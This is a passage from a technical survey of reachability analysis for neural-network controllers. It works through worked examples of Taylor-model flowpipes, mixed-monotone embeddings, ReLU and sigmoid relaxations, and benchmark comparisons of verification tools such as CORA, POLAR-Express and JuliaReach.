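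One remedy is to split the set. The re-entry paper sets a tolerance for the linearisation error and cuts the set in two when the error exceeds it, choosing the axis along which a cut reduces the error most. For the pendulum, each half has about a quarter of the original remainder. The tool must then propagate both halves, and each may need splitting again.

### Keeping higher-order terms

A tool can also keep the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion and bound only the higher-order terms. For the pendulum, the remainder is then at most about 0.00006, nearly 60 times smaller than with a linear approximation. This bound grows with the cube of the set's width, while the linear approximation's bound grows with the square, so the advantage shrinks as the set widens. For a sine whose argument ranges more than 3 radians either side of the centre, keeping the quadratic term gives a larger bound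 than the linear approximation does.

The drawback of this approach, sometimes called conservative polynomialisation, is that the simplified system is no longer linear. Polynomial differential equations have no general solution formula either, so the tool encloses them in a polynomial difference equation with uncertain terms. The resulting sets are not convex, and Althoff and colleagues represent them with polynomial zonotopes. The polynomial version fails when the sets are so wide that the higher-order terms no longer shrink, or when the polynomial zonotopes need so much order reduction that they lose precision.

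Some systems become exactly polynomial after a change of variables. If s = sin θ and c = cos θ are state variables of the pendulum, the equations are s′ = cω, c′ = −sω and ω′ = 2s + 8T, with no remainder. The tool still has to solve these equations and enclose the starting values of s and c, which lie on an arc of a circle.

### Taylor-model flowpipes

A tool can enclose the equation's solutions in a Taylor model whose variables are the starting state and time, instead of simplifying the equation. The set this Taylor model describes over one time step is called a flowpipe.

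The construction uses the fact that x′ = f(x) is equivalent to

x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds

The Picard operator takes any candidate function, inserts it on the right-hand side and returns the result as a new function. The true solution is the function that the operator leaves unchanged. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, describe the usual procedure:

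1. Apply the operator several times to a simple first guess, dropping the higher-order terms each time. This gives a polynomial.
2. Guess an interval for the polynomial's error.
3. Apply the operator once more to the polynomial plus the interval, and compute the new error interval.
4. If the new interval lies inside the guess, the guess is valid and the tool can try to tighten it. Otherwise, enlarge the guess and repeat the test.

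Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, work through an example with x′ = x², a starting value z between 1 and 1.25, and a time step of 0.125. They approximate the solution with the polynomial r = z + z²t and guess that the error e lies between -0.125 and 0.125. Substituting r + e for x in x² gives r² + 2re + e². Since r is at most 1.5, the uncertain part 2re + e² lies between -0.375 and 0.391. Integrating over the step multiplies these bounds by at most 0.125, and the integral of r² adds the terms z³t² + z⁴t³/3, which r does not contain. The new error lies between about -0.047 and 0.082, which is within the guessed range.

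This test proves that the flowpipe contains the solution, although the tool never computes the solution. The operator maps every function within the guessed error of r to another such function. Schauder's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the operator leaves one of these functions unchanged, and that function is the solution. In this example the exact solution is z/(1 − zt), and the true error is between 0 and 0.036. A second round that starts from the new interval narrows that interval to about -0.018 to 0.064.

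Enlarging the guess does not always help. With a time step of 0.5, the same calculation fails for every guess, because integration roughly doubles any positive error. The solutions all exist until t = 0.8, when the first goes to infinity. The tool has to take shorter steps.

The tool then uses the set at the end of one step as the starting set of the next. Each transition can add error, so tools usually rewrite the set in new coordinates that fit its current shape, a technique called preconditioning. The polynomials can also become very long. A polynomial of degree 5 in the starting state and time has up to 56 terms per coordinate for the pendulum and 8,568 for the airplane. *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023), a paper on the tool Ariadne, explains that moving terms with small coefficients into the interval keeps Taylor models efficient. Shen and Chou limit the polynomials to linear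 terms and a few quadratic ones, which suits graphics processors but leaves more for the interval to cover.

Taylor models keep the starting state as a variable in the polynomial, so a tool can tell which later states come from which starting states. Wang and colleagues argue that methods that track only the range of the states lose much of this information, and that the resulting errors can accumulate heavily when the plant is nonlinear or the initial set is large.

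The guarantee depends on the software performing the test and its rounding correctly. Qian and Platzer built a program that repeats the test using data exported by a tool, and applied it to 17 computations for benchmark systems without neural networks. It accepted all 8 from Ariadne and rejected all 9 from Flow* and JuliaReach. In 8 of those 9, the test failed at the first time step. A failed test does not prove that an enclosure misses any reachable states, since the enclosure might be valid for another reason. However, the failures revealed implementation errors, which Qian and Platzer used to construct other problems on which the tools' enclosures were wrong. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach, which uses Flow* for the plant, both took part in the 2026 comparison of neural-network control. Qian and Platzer did not check those results, so their findings are a reason to check them independently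 but not evidence that any particular result is false.

### One trajectory of a doubled system

Another method takes less computation because it tracks only two opposite corners of a box. This method is simplest for monotone systems, in which raising any starting coordinate or input never lowers any coordinate later. The pendulum is monotone while its angle stays between -π/2 and π/2, because a larger angle or torque increases the acceleration and a larger velocity increases the angle. The trajectory from the lower corner (1.0, 0) under the smallest possible torque therefore stays below all the others, and the trajectory from the upper corner (1.175, 0.2) under the largest torque stays above them. According to *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (2020), the box between two such trajectories is the smallest box containing the reachable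 set.

Most plants are not monotone, but many are mixed-monotone, which means that their dynamics can be separated into influences that push a coordinate up and influences that push it down. A decomposition function d(x, x̂, w, ŵ) expresses this separation. It must satisfy three conditions:

- d(x, x, w, w) = f(x, w).
- Raising w, or any coordinate of x other than xᵢ, never lowers dᵢ.
- Raising x̂ or ŵ never raises dᵢ.

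If the starting box has lower corner a and upper corner b, and the disturbance lies between w₁ and w₂, the embedding system is

a′ = d(a, b, w₁, w₂)
b′ = d(b, a, w₂, w₁)

For a mixed-monotone system with n states, the embedding system has 2n variables and no uncertainty, so one of its trajectories gives both corners of a box enclosing the reachable set at every time. *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (2020) gives this result for systems with disturbances.

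A weight on a spring, for example, follows x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁. A larger x₁ lowers x₂′, so the upper bound of x₁ sets the rate at which the lower bound of x₂ changes. The decomposition function is d = (x₂, −x̂₁), and the lower corner a and upper corner b follow a₁′ = a₂, a₂′ = −b₁, b₁′ = b₂ and b₂′ = −a₁.

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy*, construct the embedding automatically from interval arithmetic. To compute how the lower bound of xᵢ changes, the program bounds fᵢ only on the face of the box where xᵢ equals that bound, because a trajectory can cross the bound only through that face. The resulting bounds depend on how the equations are written. For x between -1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the range 0 to 4 for (x + 1)², but -1 to 4 for the equivalent x² + 2x + 1, because it treats the two occurrences of x as independent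 (dependency loss).

The embedding trajectory counts as a proof only if its numerical error has guaranteed bounds. Althoff and colleagues recommend validated integration methods to obtain them. The vehicle example in the toolbox paper uses Euler's method with a step of 0.05 seconds, which does not bound the integration error, and the software did not yet account for rounding. The example therefore illustrates the method but does not rigorously prove where the vehicle can go.

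### The wrapping effect and how linear systems avoid it

The spring example also shows how badly boxes can fit because of the wrapping effect, which here acts continuously. The true reachable set rotates in the plane without growing. In the embedding system, however, the width of the box in each coordinate grows at a rate equal to its width in the other. The sides of a square box therefore grow by a factor of eᵗ, or about 535 over one full rotation.

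The TORA benchmark in the 2026 comparison contains this spring, attached to a cart that the network stabilises by rotating a weight. In one task, the cart's position and velocity each start in a range of width 0.02 and must enter a goal region of width 0.3 in both coordinates within 5 seconds. A plain box embedding would produce a box at least 3 wide by the end. The tool immrax instead verified the task with an embedding system for polytopes, but only under the assumption that the network reacts continuously.

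Linear systems can avoid the effect altogether. Suppose that x⁺ = Ax + w in each step. After k steps, the reachable set is

AᵏX₀ ⊕ W ⊕ AW ⊕ … ⊕ Aᵏ⁻¹W

The obvious method multiplies the whole set by A at every step, adds W and simplifies the result. The errors from each simplification are then rotated and enclosed again at the next step, so they compound. Althoff and colleagues describe a method that instead keeps AᵏX₀ and AᵏW as two separate sets, which never gain generators, and adds each new AᵏW to a running total that it never multiplies again. Even if the total is stored as a box, the errors do not compound, because the box around a sum of sets is exactly the sum of their boxes.

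For example, let A be a rotation by 45 degrees, let W be the square from -1 to 1 in both coordinates, and let the initial set be the origin. After eight steps, enclosing the whole set in a box at each step gives a square that extends 36.2 units from the centre along each axis. The separate calculation gives a square that extends 9.7 units, which is the smallest possible box.

This method relies on superposition, the property that the effects of the starting state and of each disturbance add up, which nonlinear systems lack. A tool that linearises a nonlinear plant uses a different matrix and error bound at each step, and both depend on the whole set computed so far. The tool can therefore only reduce the wrapping effect, for example with preconditioning, polynomial zonotopes or splitting.

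*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) attributes the exponential growth of boxes to the rate at which the closed loop expands, the initial width of the box, and the error in bounding the network. Its algorithm monitors how fast each box expands and splits only those likely to become too wide. On one benchmark, it improved accuracy by 33 per cent in a quarter of the time that the best existing splitting methods needed.

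### Varying and constant disturbances

Disturbances enlarge the set at every step. For a linear system x′ = Ax + w and a time step τ, Althoff and colleagues give the recurrence

Sₖ = e^(Aτ)Sₖ₋₁ ⊕ τW ⊕ βB

The matrix e^(Aτ) moves the previous set forward in time. The set τW approximates what the disturbance can add during the step, and a small ball βB, whose radius shrinks with τ², covers the approximation error. Conservative linearisation adds the linearisation error to W. In a Taylor model, a disturbance that varies arbitrarily with time cannot be a variable of the polynomial, so its effect goes into the error interval at every step.

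A simpler option is to assume that the disturbance w is unknown but constant. The tool then adds w to the state with the equation w′ = 0. This usually gives tighter enclosures because the analysis can use the fact that w keeps the same value throughout, but the resulting proof doesn't cover disturbances that vary over time.

A varying disturbance can move the state much further than a constant one. Suppose a force w between -ε and ε acts on the spring, so that x₂′ = −x₁ + w, and the weight starts at rest. A constant force moves the weight at most 2ε from its starting point. A force that changes sign every half-oscillation can add another 2ε each time, so after five full oscillations the weight is 20ε away. A proof that considers only constant forces does not cover this case. In monotone systems, such a proof is sufficient because the largest and smallest constant disturbances bound the effect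 of every varying one.

The unicycle benchmark models a car that must reach a small goal within 10 seconds, with an acceleration error w of at most 0.0001 in either direction. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach models w as a constant with an uncertain initial value. Simulated cars reach the goal only at the last moment, so the analysis had to be precise. JuliaReach split the initial set into 21 boxes and verified the benchmark in about 7 seconds.

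That result covers every starting state in the initial set and every constant w in the permitted range, but not an acceleration error that changes while the car is driving. The benchmark describes w only as a bounded error, which could mean constant or varying, but the standard definition of a reachable set lets the disturbance change at any moment. CORA and CROWN-Reach also verified the unicycle, and the comparison lists all three results simply as "verified".

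The practical difference is probably small here. If the commands were fixed, no disturbance in the permitted range could change the speed by more than 0.001 over the 10 seconds, and the goal allows speeds from -0.3 to 0.3. But the network responds to the changed state every 0.2 seconds, so a varying disturbance could produce a sequence of commands that no constant disturbance would. A tool could cover more cases by giving w a new, independent value in each of the 50 control periods, although the proof would still not cover disturbances that change within a period.

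## Propagating sets through the neural network and closing the loop

To propagate a reachable set R through a control period, a tool needs the image { κ(x) : x ∈ R }, which contains every command the network could output. It must also track which commands go with which states, because a command that is safe in one state may be dangerous in another.

### The exact image of a ReLU network

If a ReLU neuron's input has the same sign throughout a set, the neuron acts linearly on the set. When the input takes both signs, a tool can cut the set where the input is zero and treat the two parts separately. The next neuron may cut each part again, so v neurons can produce 2ᵛ convex sets in the worst case, according to Kochdumper and colleagues.

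If just 20 of the 128 hidden neurons in the navigation robot's network split every piece in two, a single control period would produce more than a million pieces. The tool would then have to pass each piece through the plant and back into the network another 29 times.

Early tools computed exact images using polytopes or star sets. To limit the number of pieces over many control periods, the tools merged the pieces into a convex hull or a box. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, this merging often caused large over-approximations, which wasted much of the effort of computing the image exactly. Most current methods enclose the image from the start.

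### Replacing each neuron with a line or a parabola

An enclosure method replaces each activation function with a simpler function and an error bound, much as conservative linearisation does for the plant. The algorithm that Kochdumper and colleagues added to CORA works through the network layer by layer:

1. Multiply the current set by the layer's weights and add the biases, which gives the inputs to the neurons.
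2. Find a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron's input y.
3. Choose a line or a quadratic that approximates the activation function between l and u.
4. Apply this approximation to the set.
5. Bound the approximation error and add the resulting interval to the set.

The result is the input set for the next layer. In this section, u is the upper bound of a neuron's input, and κ(x) is the command.

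A ReLU neuron needs an approximation only if l < 0 < u. The linear version is

ReLU(y) ≈ uy/(u − l) + (−ul)/(2(u − l)), with an error of at most ±(−ul)/(2(u − l))

This line has slope u/(u − l) and runs midway between two parallel lines that enclose the graph of the ReLU. One passes through the origin, and the other joins the ends of the graph at (l, 0) and (u, u). The parallelogram between them has twice the area of the triangle that is the smallest convex region containing the graph. Unlike ordinary zonotopes, star sets can use this triangle directly.

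The quadratic version is

g(y) = u(y − l)²/(u − l)²

The parabola touches zero at the lower input bound l and meets the ReLU again at the upper bound u. For inputs between -1 and 1, it is (y + 1)²/4, which never falls below the ReLU and exceeds it by at most 0.25. Its error interval therefore has width 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the line.

The parabola fits worse when the range lies mostly on one side of zero. For inputs between -1 and 9, its error interval is about 1.87 wide, compared with 0.9 for the line. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest computing several approximations in parallel and keeping the one with the smallest error.

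POLAR-Express, a tool by Wang and colleagues, uses Bernstein polynomials for ReLU neurons. A Bernstein polynomial blends the function's values at evenly spaced points of the range. Because the ReLU is convex, the polynomial never falls below it, and Wang and colleagues prove that the gap is largest at y = 0. The tool shifts the polynomial down by half of that gap and adds an error interval that extends the same distance above and below it. For inputs between -1 and 1, the quadratic Bernstein polynomial is the same parabola as before. For inputs between -1 and 9, its error interval is 0.81 wide, slightly narrower than the line's.

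Smooth activation functions always need an approximation. For tanh, the linear approximation uses the smaller of the slopes at l and u. For inputs between -1 and 1, this slope is 0.42 and the error is at most ±0.34. For a quadratic approximation, Kochdumper and colleagues fit a curve to ten sample points. They then compute the error at closely spaced points and use a bound on the error's slope to limit how much it could grow between them.

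Quadratics keep more information than lines but lengthen the set's description. Squaring a polynomial with h terms can produce h(h + 1)/2 products, in addition to the original h terms. A polynomial zonotope with 10 dependent generators can therefore have 65 after one layer and 2,210 after two. The tool can shorten the description with order reduction or use lines in some layers. For a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratics in the first two layers and lines in the rest. By also splitting the input set, they verified five test properties in less than half a second each.

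### Why bounds on the commands are not enough

Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of enclosure. A range enclosure is a set that contains all the network's outputs. A functional enclosure describes how the output depends on the input. It can consist of a formula p and an interval I such that κ(x) lies in p(x) ⊕ I for every x in R.

The difference matters even for a system with one state variable and two neurons:

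x⁺ = x + κ(x) + w, where κ(x) = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x)

The state x starts between -1 and 1, and the disturbance w lies between -0.1 and 0.1. The two neurons together compute −0.5x, so the controller halves the state at each step. The true reachable set shrinks from a radius (half-width) of 1 to 0.6 after one step and 0.4 after two.

Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU's output between 0 and 1, so the command lies between -0.5 and 0.5, which is its exact range. But when the tool adds the command to the state, it allows every combination of the two, including a state of 1 with a command of +0.5, even though the network's command in that state is -0.5. The computed radius is 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6, so the enclosure grows while the true set shrinks. All of this error is dependency loss, and a better range for the commands could not reduce it.

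The linear relaxation keeps the connection between state and command. It gives ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 + e₁ and ReLU(−x) = −0.5x + 0.25 + e₂, where both errors lie between -0.25 and 0.25. Substituting these expressions gives

κ(x) = −0.5x − 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂

The tool can now combine x and −0.5x before it computes any bounds. The new radius is 0.85, of which the state contributes 0.5, the errors 0.25 and the disturbance 0.1.

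With the quadratic, the squared terms from the two neurons cancel and again leave −0.5x. The errors now contribute only 0.125, so the radius is 0.725.

The relaxations adapt to the new range at the next step. If r is the current radius, each method has a simple rule for the next one:

| Method | Next radius | After one step | After two steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.5r + 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
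| Intervals | 1.5r + 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | grows without limit |
| Linear relaxation | 0.75r + 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.7375 | 0.4 |
| Quadratic relaxation | 0.625r + 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.553 | 0.267 |

The relaxations are still loose because of a smaller dependency loss. In the linear version, e₁ and e₂ both equal |x|/2 − 0.25, so they would cancel if the tool tracked the relation between them. It treats them as independent because it approximated the neurons separately. Kochdumper and colleagues mention methods that approximate several neurons together to capture such relations.

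Some verifiers, such as CROWN, use separate upper and lower lines for each neuron, and these do not have to be parallel. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so the tool can choose the slope of the lower line. The best choice depends on what it needs to bound:

- With slope 0 for the lower line, the upper bound on the command is 0.25 − 0.25x. Its maximum is 0.5, which is the largest command the network can actually issue. However, the bound on x + κ(x) is 0.25 + 0.75x, which reaches 1, so the next radius is 1.1.
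- With slope 1, the upper bound on the command is 0.25 − 0.75x. This allows commands of up to 1, twice the true maximum. But the bound on x + κ(x) is 0.25 + 0.25x, which is at most 0.5, so the next radius is exactly 0.6.

Lines that give the tightest range of commands can therefore give a looser bound on the next state.

### Combining states and commands

In each control period, the closed-loop algorithm of Kochdumper and colleagues computes a set that contains all the commands the network can produce, combines states and commands into one set of pairs, and propagates that set through the plant. It then drops the command coordinates to get the next reachable set.

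A tool that pairs states with commands can keep or lose the connection between them. CORA keeps it by using the same dependent factors in both. In the example above, the state is x = α₁, and the quadratic relaxation gives the command as −0.5α₁ + 0.0625β₁ + 0.0625β₂. The pairs form a narrow band with area 0.5 around the line κ(x) = −0.5x. Combining the two ranges without the shared factor would give a rectangle with area 2.5, which includes impossible pairs such as a state of 1 and a command of +0.5.

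Taylor-model tools can also preserve how the current state depends on the starting state. Wang and colleagues call only such methods "functional". They class CORA as a range method because its polynomial zonotopes are not written in terms of the starting state and time. However, CORA's shared factors still link the command to the current state, so it avoids the dependency loss that occurs with interval methods in the example.

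### What each tool carries from the network to the plant

The main methods differ in how they analyse the network and how much of the connection between state and command reaches the plant model.

| Tool | Treatment of the network | What the plant analysis receives |
|---|---|---|
| Verisig | A hybrid automaton that represents neurons as extra state variables | The automaton, joined to the plant |
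| ReachNN | One Bernstein polynomial for the whole network | A polynomial in the state, with an error interval |
| POLAR-Express | Taylor or Bernstein polynomials, layer by layer | A polynomial in the starting state, with an error interval |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes, layer by layer | Commands from a zonotope, for use with Taylor models |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes, layer by layer | Commands that share factors with the state |
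| CROWN-Reach | Upper and lower linear bounds | Linear functions of the state, for use with Taylor models |
| Reach-SDP | Quadratic constraints on the neurons | Constraints for a joint semidefinite program |
| ReachLP | Upper and lower linear bounds | Linear bounds for a joint linear program |
| OvertPoly | Exact constraints with binary variables | Constraints for a joint mixed-integer program |

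The sigmoid function σ(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ), and tanh satisfies a similar one. The original Verisig uses this property to analyse both the network and the plant with a tool for differential equations. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that this makes the combined system very high-dimensional and slow to analyse. Verisig 2.0 instead propagates Taylor models through the network.

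ReachNN approximates the whole network at once with a Bernstein polynomial, which it builds by evaluating the network at sample points. A polynomial of degree 3 in each of n variables needs 4ⁿ samples, which is 16 for the two-dimensional pendulum but nearly 17 million for the twelve-dimensional airplane. Wang and colleagues say that such whole-network methods cannot handle more than a few dimensions.

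POLAR-Express avoids this problem because each neuron's activation function has only one input. For smooth activation functions, it tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial. Wang and colleagues found that the polynomial with the smaller error for the neuron alone can give a larger error once the tool substitutes the neuron's input. The tool therefore compares the errors after the substitution.

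It also limits the wrapping effect within the network by storing the original error intervals together with the matrices that later layers apply to them, and computing a box only at the end. However, the computing time grows with the square of the number of layers rather than linearly.

JuliaReach converts Taylor models into zonotopes before it analyses the network. Kochdumper and colleagues identify the loss of dependencies in this conversion as its main weakness. They tested their own network analysis on random networks with two inputs, two outputs and 50 hidden neurons. Polynomial zonotopes followed the dents in the set of network outputs, while zonotopes and star sets filled them in. Taylor models captured some of the dents but were less precise, partly because their error boxes grew quickly.

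CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds from a CROWN-type verifier with Taylor models for the plant, so the plant analysis can use the command's dependence on the state. These bounds may be precise enough for a plant that is nearly linear over one control period. They are loose when the network is strongly nonlinear over the current set, unless the tool splits the set.

Reach-SDP and ReachLP bound the next state directly, without computing a separate set of commands. Both were designed for plants with linear, discrete-time dynamics. Reach-SDP describes each ReLU with quadratic constraints, such as v(v − y) = 0 for input y and output v, and then solves a semidefinite program, which is a convex optimisation problem over matrices. ReachLP replaces the network with linear upper and lower bounds and maximises the next state in each chosen direction. For the two-neuron example, with all slopes equal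 to 0.5, ReachLP gives the same radius of 0.85 as the linear relaxation.

*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, which introduced ReachLP, reports that ReachLP's sets are looser than Reach-SDP's but much faster to compute. Splitting the initial set used some of the saved time and made ReachLP's sets tighter than Reach-SDP's.

### Encoding the network and the plant exactly or almost exactly

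Mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, can represent a ReLU network without any approximation. For a neuron with input y and output v, Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, use a standard set of constraints:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ y, v ≤ uz, v ≤ y − l(1 − z), with z equal to 0 or 1

If z is 1, these constraints force v to equal y. If z is 0, they force v to be zero.

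The OvertPoly algorithm also needs piecewise-linear bounds for the plant. It splits functions of one variable, such as the cosine, wherever their curvature changes sign, and bounds each part with tangents and chords. To bound a product such as x₄ cos x₃ in the unicycle benchmark, it combines the bounds of the two factors in each cell of a grid. The resulting bounds can be loose, so the algorithm can replace this step with tighter linear inequalities for products.

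An optimisation solver then finds the smallest and largest possible next values of each state variable. In the two-neuron example, the result is exactly 0.6 after one step and 0.4 after two. The solver cannot pair a state with the wrong command, because the state determines the command.

With several state variables, the resulting bounds form a box, so the algorithm loses the dependencies between the variables after each step. Encoding several steps in one optimisation problem can postpone this loss, but each additional step needs another copy of the network and the plant. The unicycle's network has 500 hidden neurons, so a five-step problem can have 2,500 binary variables for the network alone. Akinwande and colleagues reduce the problem by leaving out parts of the model that cannot affect the variable being bounded, but the worst-case solving time still grows exponentially with the number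 of binary variables.

Akinwande and colleagues compared OvertPoly with CORA and OVERTVerify, an earlier mixed-integer method, on benchmarks with ReLU controllers. OVERTVerify handles products and other arithmetic operations as extra constraints, while OvertPoly combines the operands' bounds first and encodes only the result. They report that OvertPoly performed better than both. It supports only ReLU networks, and only discrete-time plants, so its proofs do not cover the motion between time steps.

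### How the propagation methods compare in experiments

Kochdumper and colleagues compared CORA's new algorithm with published results from other tools, whose developers had chosen the settings. CORA verified the unicycle benchmark in 3 seconds, while JuliaReach took 93 and Sherlock, which fits polynomials to samples of the network, took 526. On the TORA benchmark with a sigmoid controller, CORA took 1 second, Verisig 2.0 took 83, Verisig took 136 and an improved version of ReachNN took 13,402. CORA failed to verify one small benchmark with a tanh controller, which POLAR, the predecessor of POLAR-Express, verified in 3 seconds.

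These times came from different computers, so small differences mean little. Wang and colleagues instead ran seven tools on the same machine, although only CROWN could use its graphics processor. They adjusted each tool's settings for each benchmark and tried to make the enclosures similarly tight before comparing times. The tests covered 30 combinations of benchmark and network, with up to twelve state variables.

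POLAR-Express reached a definite verdict on all 30 cases. A baseline that passed plain output ranges from the CROWN verifier to the plant tool Flow* reached a verdict on only two. CROWN's ranges can be tight, but the baseline could not track how the commands depended on the states, which was also the problem with intervals in the two-neuron example. CORA and JuliaReach did much better, even though Wang and colleagues class both as range methods. Of the 28 cases for which the paper reports their results, CORA reached a verdict on 25 and JuliaReach on 18.

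The most difficult benchmark was a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a controller with three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. POLAR-Express was the only tool that verified it, taking about 530 seconds, of which about 320 were spent on the network. Verisig 2.0 ran for nearly five hours before failing during the first control step, and JuliaReach's enclosure became too large after 25 steps.

POLAR-Express was not always the fastest, however. On a six-dimensional attitude-control benchmark, it took about 9 seconds, while CORA took 2 seconds. CORA and JuliaReach were also somewhat faster on the spacecraft docking benchmark.

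Wang and colleagues also reported possible soundness errors in CORA. On the quadrotor, its computed sets did not contain all the simulated trajectories. On another benchmark, both its sets and its simulations differed from those of the other tools, so the discrepancy may have come from a difference in the model or its settings rather than from the set propagation.

The two comparisons also show how much computing times depend on the implementation. For an adaptive cruise control benchmark with a tanh network, Kochdumper and colleagues list a published time of 312 seconds for POLAR. Wang and colleagues measured about 4.5 seconds, nearly 70 times faster, with the single-threaded version of POLAR-Express, which they describe as identical to POLAR for networks without ReLU neurons.

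### Polynomials that fit the whole input range

Taylor polynomials are most accurate near the centre of a neuron's input range, but an enclosure needs a small error across the whole range. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) instead uses Chebyshev polynomials, which match the activation function at points spread across the range and concentrated towards its ends. The rest of the method uses ordinary polynomial zonotopes.

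The change matters most when a smooth neuron has a wide range of inputs. The Taylor series of the sigmoid around zero converges only for inputs between -π and π, because the function has singularities at ±πi. For tanh, the limit is π/2. Beyond these limits, adding more terms eventually makes the approximation worse.

For a sigmoid with inputs between -4 and 4, Xie and Alanwar give these maximum errors:

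| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.000000000058 |

The sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1, so the Taylor errors make the enclosure useless here. Bernstein polynomials improve only slowly as the degree increases. Xie and Alanwar prove that a Chebyshev polynomial can approximate the sigmoid to any desired accuracy over an input range of any width. For very wide ranges, the required degree grows roughly in proportion to the width.

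Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials both have error bounds. For bounds that use only the largest value of the function's derivative of order N + 1, the bound for a Chebyshev polynomial of degree N is 2ᴺ times smaller than the bound for a Taylor polynomial of the same degree, or 16 times smaller for degree 4.

The improvement in closed loops was much smaller. Xie and Alanwar ran the same analysis with both types of polynomial on published benchmarks that included TORA and adaptive cruise control. Both versions verified every specification, and their enclosures agreed to eight significant digits because the neurons' input ranges were too narrow for the choice of polynomial to matter.

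TORA's initial set was then enlarged until each analysis failed. With the sigmoid controller, the Taylor version worked until the set was 76 times its published width, and the Chebyshev version until it was 102 times as wide. With the tanh controller, the Taylor version reached 108 times the published width and the Chebyshev version 181 times. The enclosures were loose near these widths. At 82 times the published width, the Chebyshev enclosure for the sigmoid controller was about eight times as wide as the true reachable set. When the safety limits were close to the published ones, both versions could verify equally large initial sets, because the true trajectories already came close to the safety limits.

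Part of the Chebyshev version's advantage in early experiments came from better error bounds. On some test systems, it initially handled sets 1.33 to 1.38 times as wide as the Taylor version could. After Xie and Alanwar gave the Taylor version tighter error bounds, the ratio fell to between 1.09 and 1.22. Repeatedly enclosing the set in a box then limited both versions more than the choice of polynomial did.

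ReLU controllers did not benefit, and the Chebyshev version did slightly worse on isolated ReLU layers. The proofs also cover only a discrete-time model, which advances the plant with a fixed numerical integration formula. To cover the plant's real motion at the sampling times, a tool would have to add a bound on the integration error. It would need a further enclosure to cover the motion between those times.

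Splitting the initial set can have much the same effect as changing the polynomials. On one test system, the Taylor version needed two to four pieces to cover initial sets that the Chebyshev version covered with one to three.

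## Checking the computed set against goals and unsafe regions

Propagation gives a tool enclosures of the states at a single moment, such as the end of a control period, and enclosures of all states reached during a time step. The tool compares these sets with the avoid set A and the goal G to produce a verdict.

### What the tests prove

The proof that the system avoids A has two premises:

1. The enclosure of the reachable tube contains every state on every trajectory up to the deadline.
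2. The enclosure and A have no state in common.

If a trajectory entered A, its state at that moment would lie in both sets, which the second premise rules out. The proof that the system reaches G is similar:

1. The enclosure at some time t, no later than the deadline, contains the state of every trajectory at that time.
2. This enclosure lies inside G.

Every trajectory is therefore in the goal at time t. In both proofs, the first premise holds if the propagation method is sound, and checking the second is a geometric problem.

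A failed geometric test doesn't show whether the system violates its specification, because the enclosure may be too loose. The exception is when the enclosure lies completely inside the unsafe set A, since the true states must then be in A too. A tool can therefore confirm a violation found in simulation by enclosing the trajectory from a single starting state and checking that the enclosure lies inside A.

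Suppose the two-neuron system x⁺ = x + κ(x) + w must be in the goal [-0.6, 0.6] after two steps. Its true reachable set is then [-0.4, 0.4], so the controller succeeds. The linear relaxation gives the enclosure [-0.7375, 0.7375], which extends beyond the goal, so the tool returns "unknown". The quadratic relaxation gives [-0.553, 0.553], so the tool returns "verified". With a deadline of four steps, the linear relaxation would also succeed, because its radius would be down to 0.590. It would also succeed after two steps if the tool split the initial set at zero. The enclosure for the piece from 0 to 1 would be [-0.193, 0.443], and the enclosure for the other piece would be its mirror image.

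The goal test is stricter than the reach-avoid specification, which lets each trajectory arrive at its own time. Suppose a vehicle starts anywhere between 0 and 1 on a line, moves at speed 1 and must visit the range from 2 to 2.5 within three seconds. Every trajectory does so, but the reachable set is always 1 unit wide, so it never fits inside the goal. Splitting the initial set in half lets the test pass, because the set reached from the front half fits after 1.5 seconds and the set reached from the back half fits after 2.

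Enclosures for a single moment are usually smaller than those for a whole time step. For the unicycle benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach evaluates its Taylor model at exactly 10 seconds instead of over the last time interval, which makes the goal test more precise. Avoidance tests must cover the whole time step, because a vehicle could hit an obstacle between two sampling times.

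### Inequalities and linear programs

The easiest region to test is a halfspace, the set of all x with a·x ≤ b. A zonotope with centre c and generators gᵢ lies inside it exactly when

a·c + Σᵢ |a·gᵢ| ≤ b

The left side is the zonotope's support function in direction a. Each term uses whichever sign of its factor moves the point furthest in that direction.

For example, the cart's zonotope after one second, including the push, has centre (2, 2) and generators (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1). Suppose the position may exceed the speed by at most 2, so that a = (1, -1) and b = 2. The left side is 0 + 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is less than 2, so the cart passes. A box around the same zonotope would fail, because it contains points where the position exceeds the speed by 4.5.

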